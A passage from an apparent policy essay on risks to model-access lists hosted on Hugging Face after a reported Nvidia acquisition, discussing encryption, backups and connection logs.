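The second event was an acquisition rather than an intrusion. In September, The Next Web reported that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave the platform open. Nvidia is a Glasswing launch partner and sells the processors on which most large models run. Its sales staff could use a list of laboratories approved for a trillion-parameter model to identify likely customers. Nothing suggests that Nvidia plans to do this, but a developer that chose Hugging Face for its independence had no say in the sale.

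A company that buys a host also acquires the host's records. If the access list is encrypted and the host has no keys, the buyer can read no more of it than the host could, though it may also acquire years of connection logs. A developer with a readable list on the platform can delete it before the sale is complete, but cannot check whether copies remain in the backups. Switching to a hidden list afterwards protects only members approved from then on, because the old records already contain the others' names.
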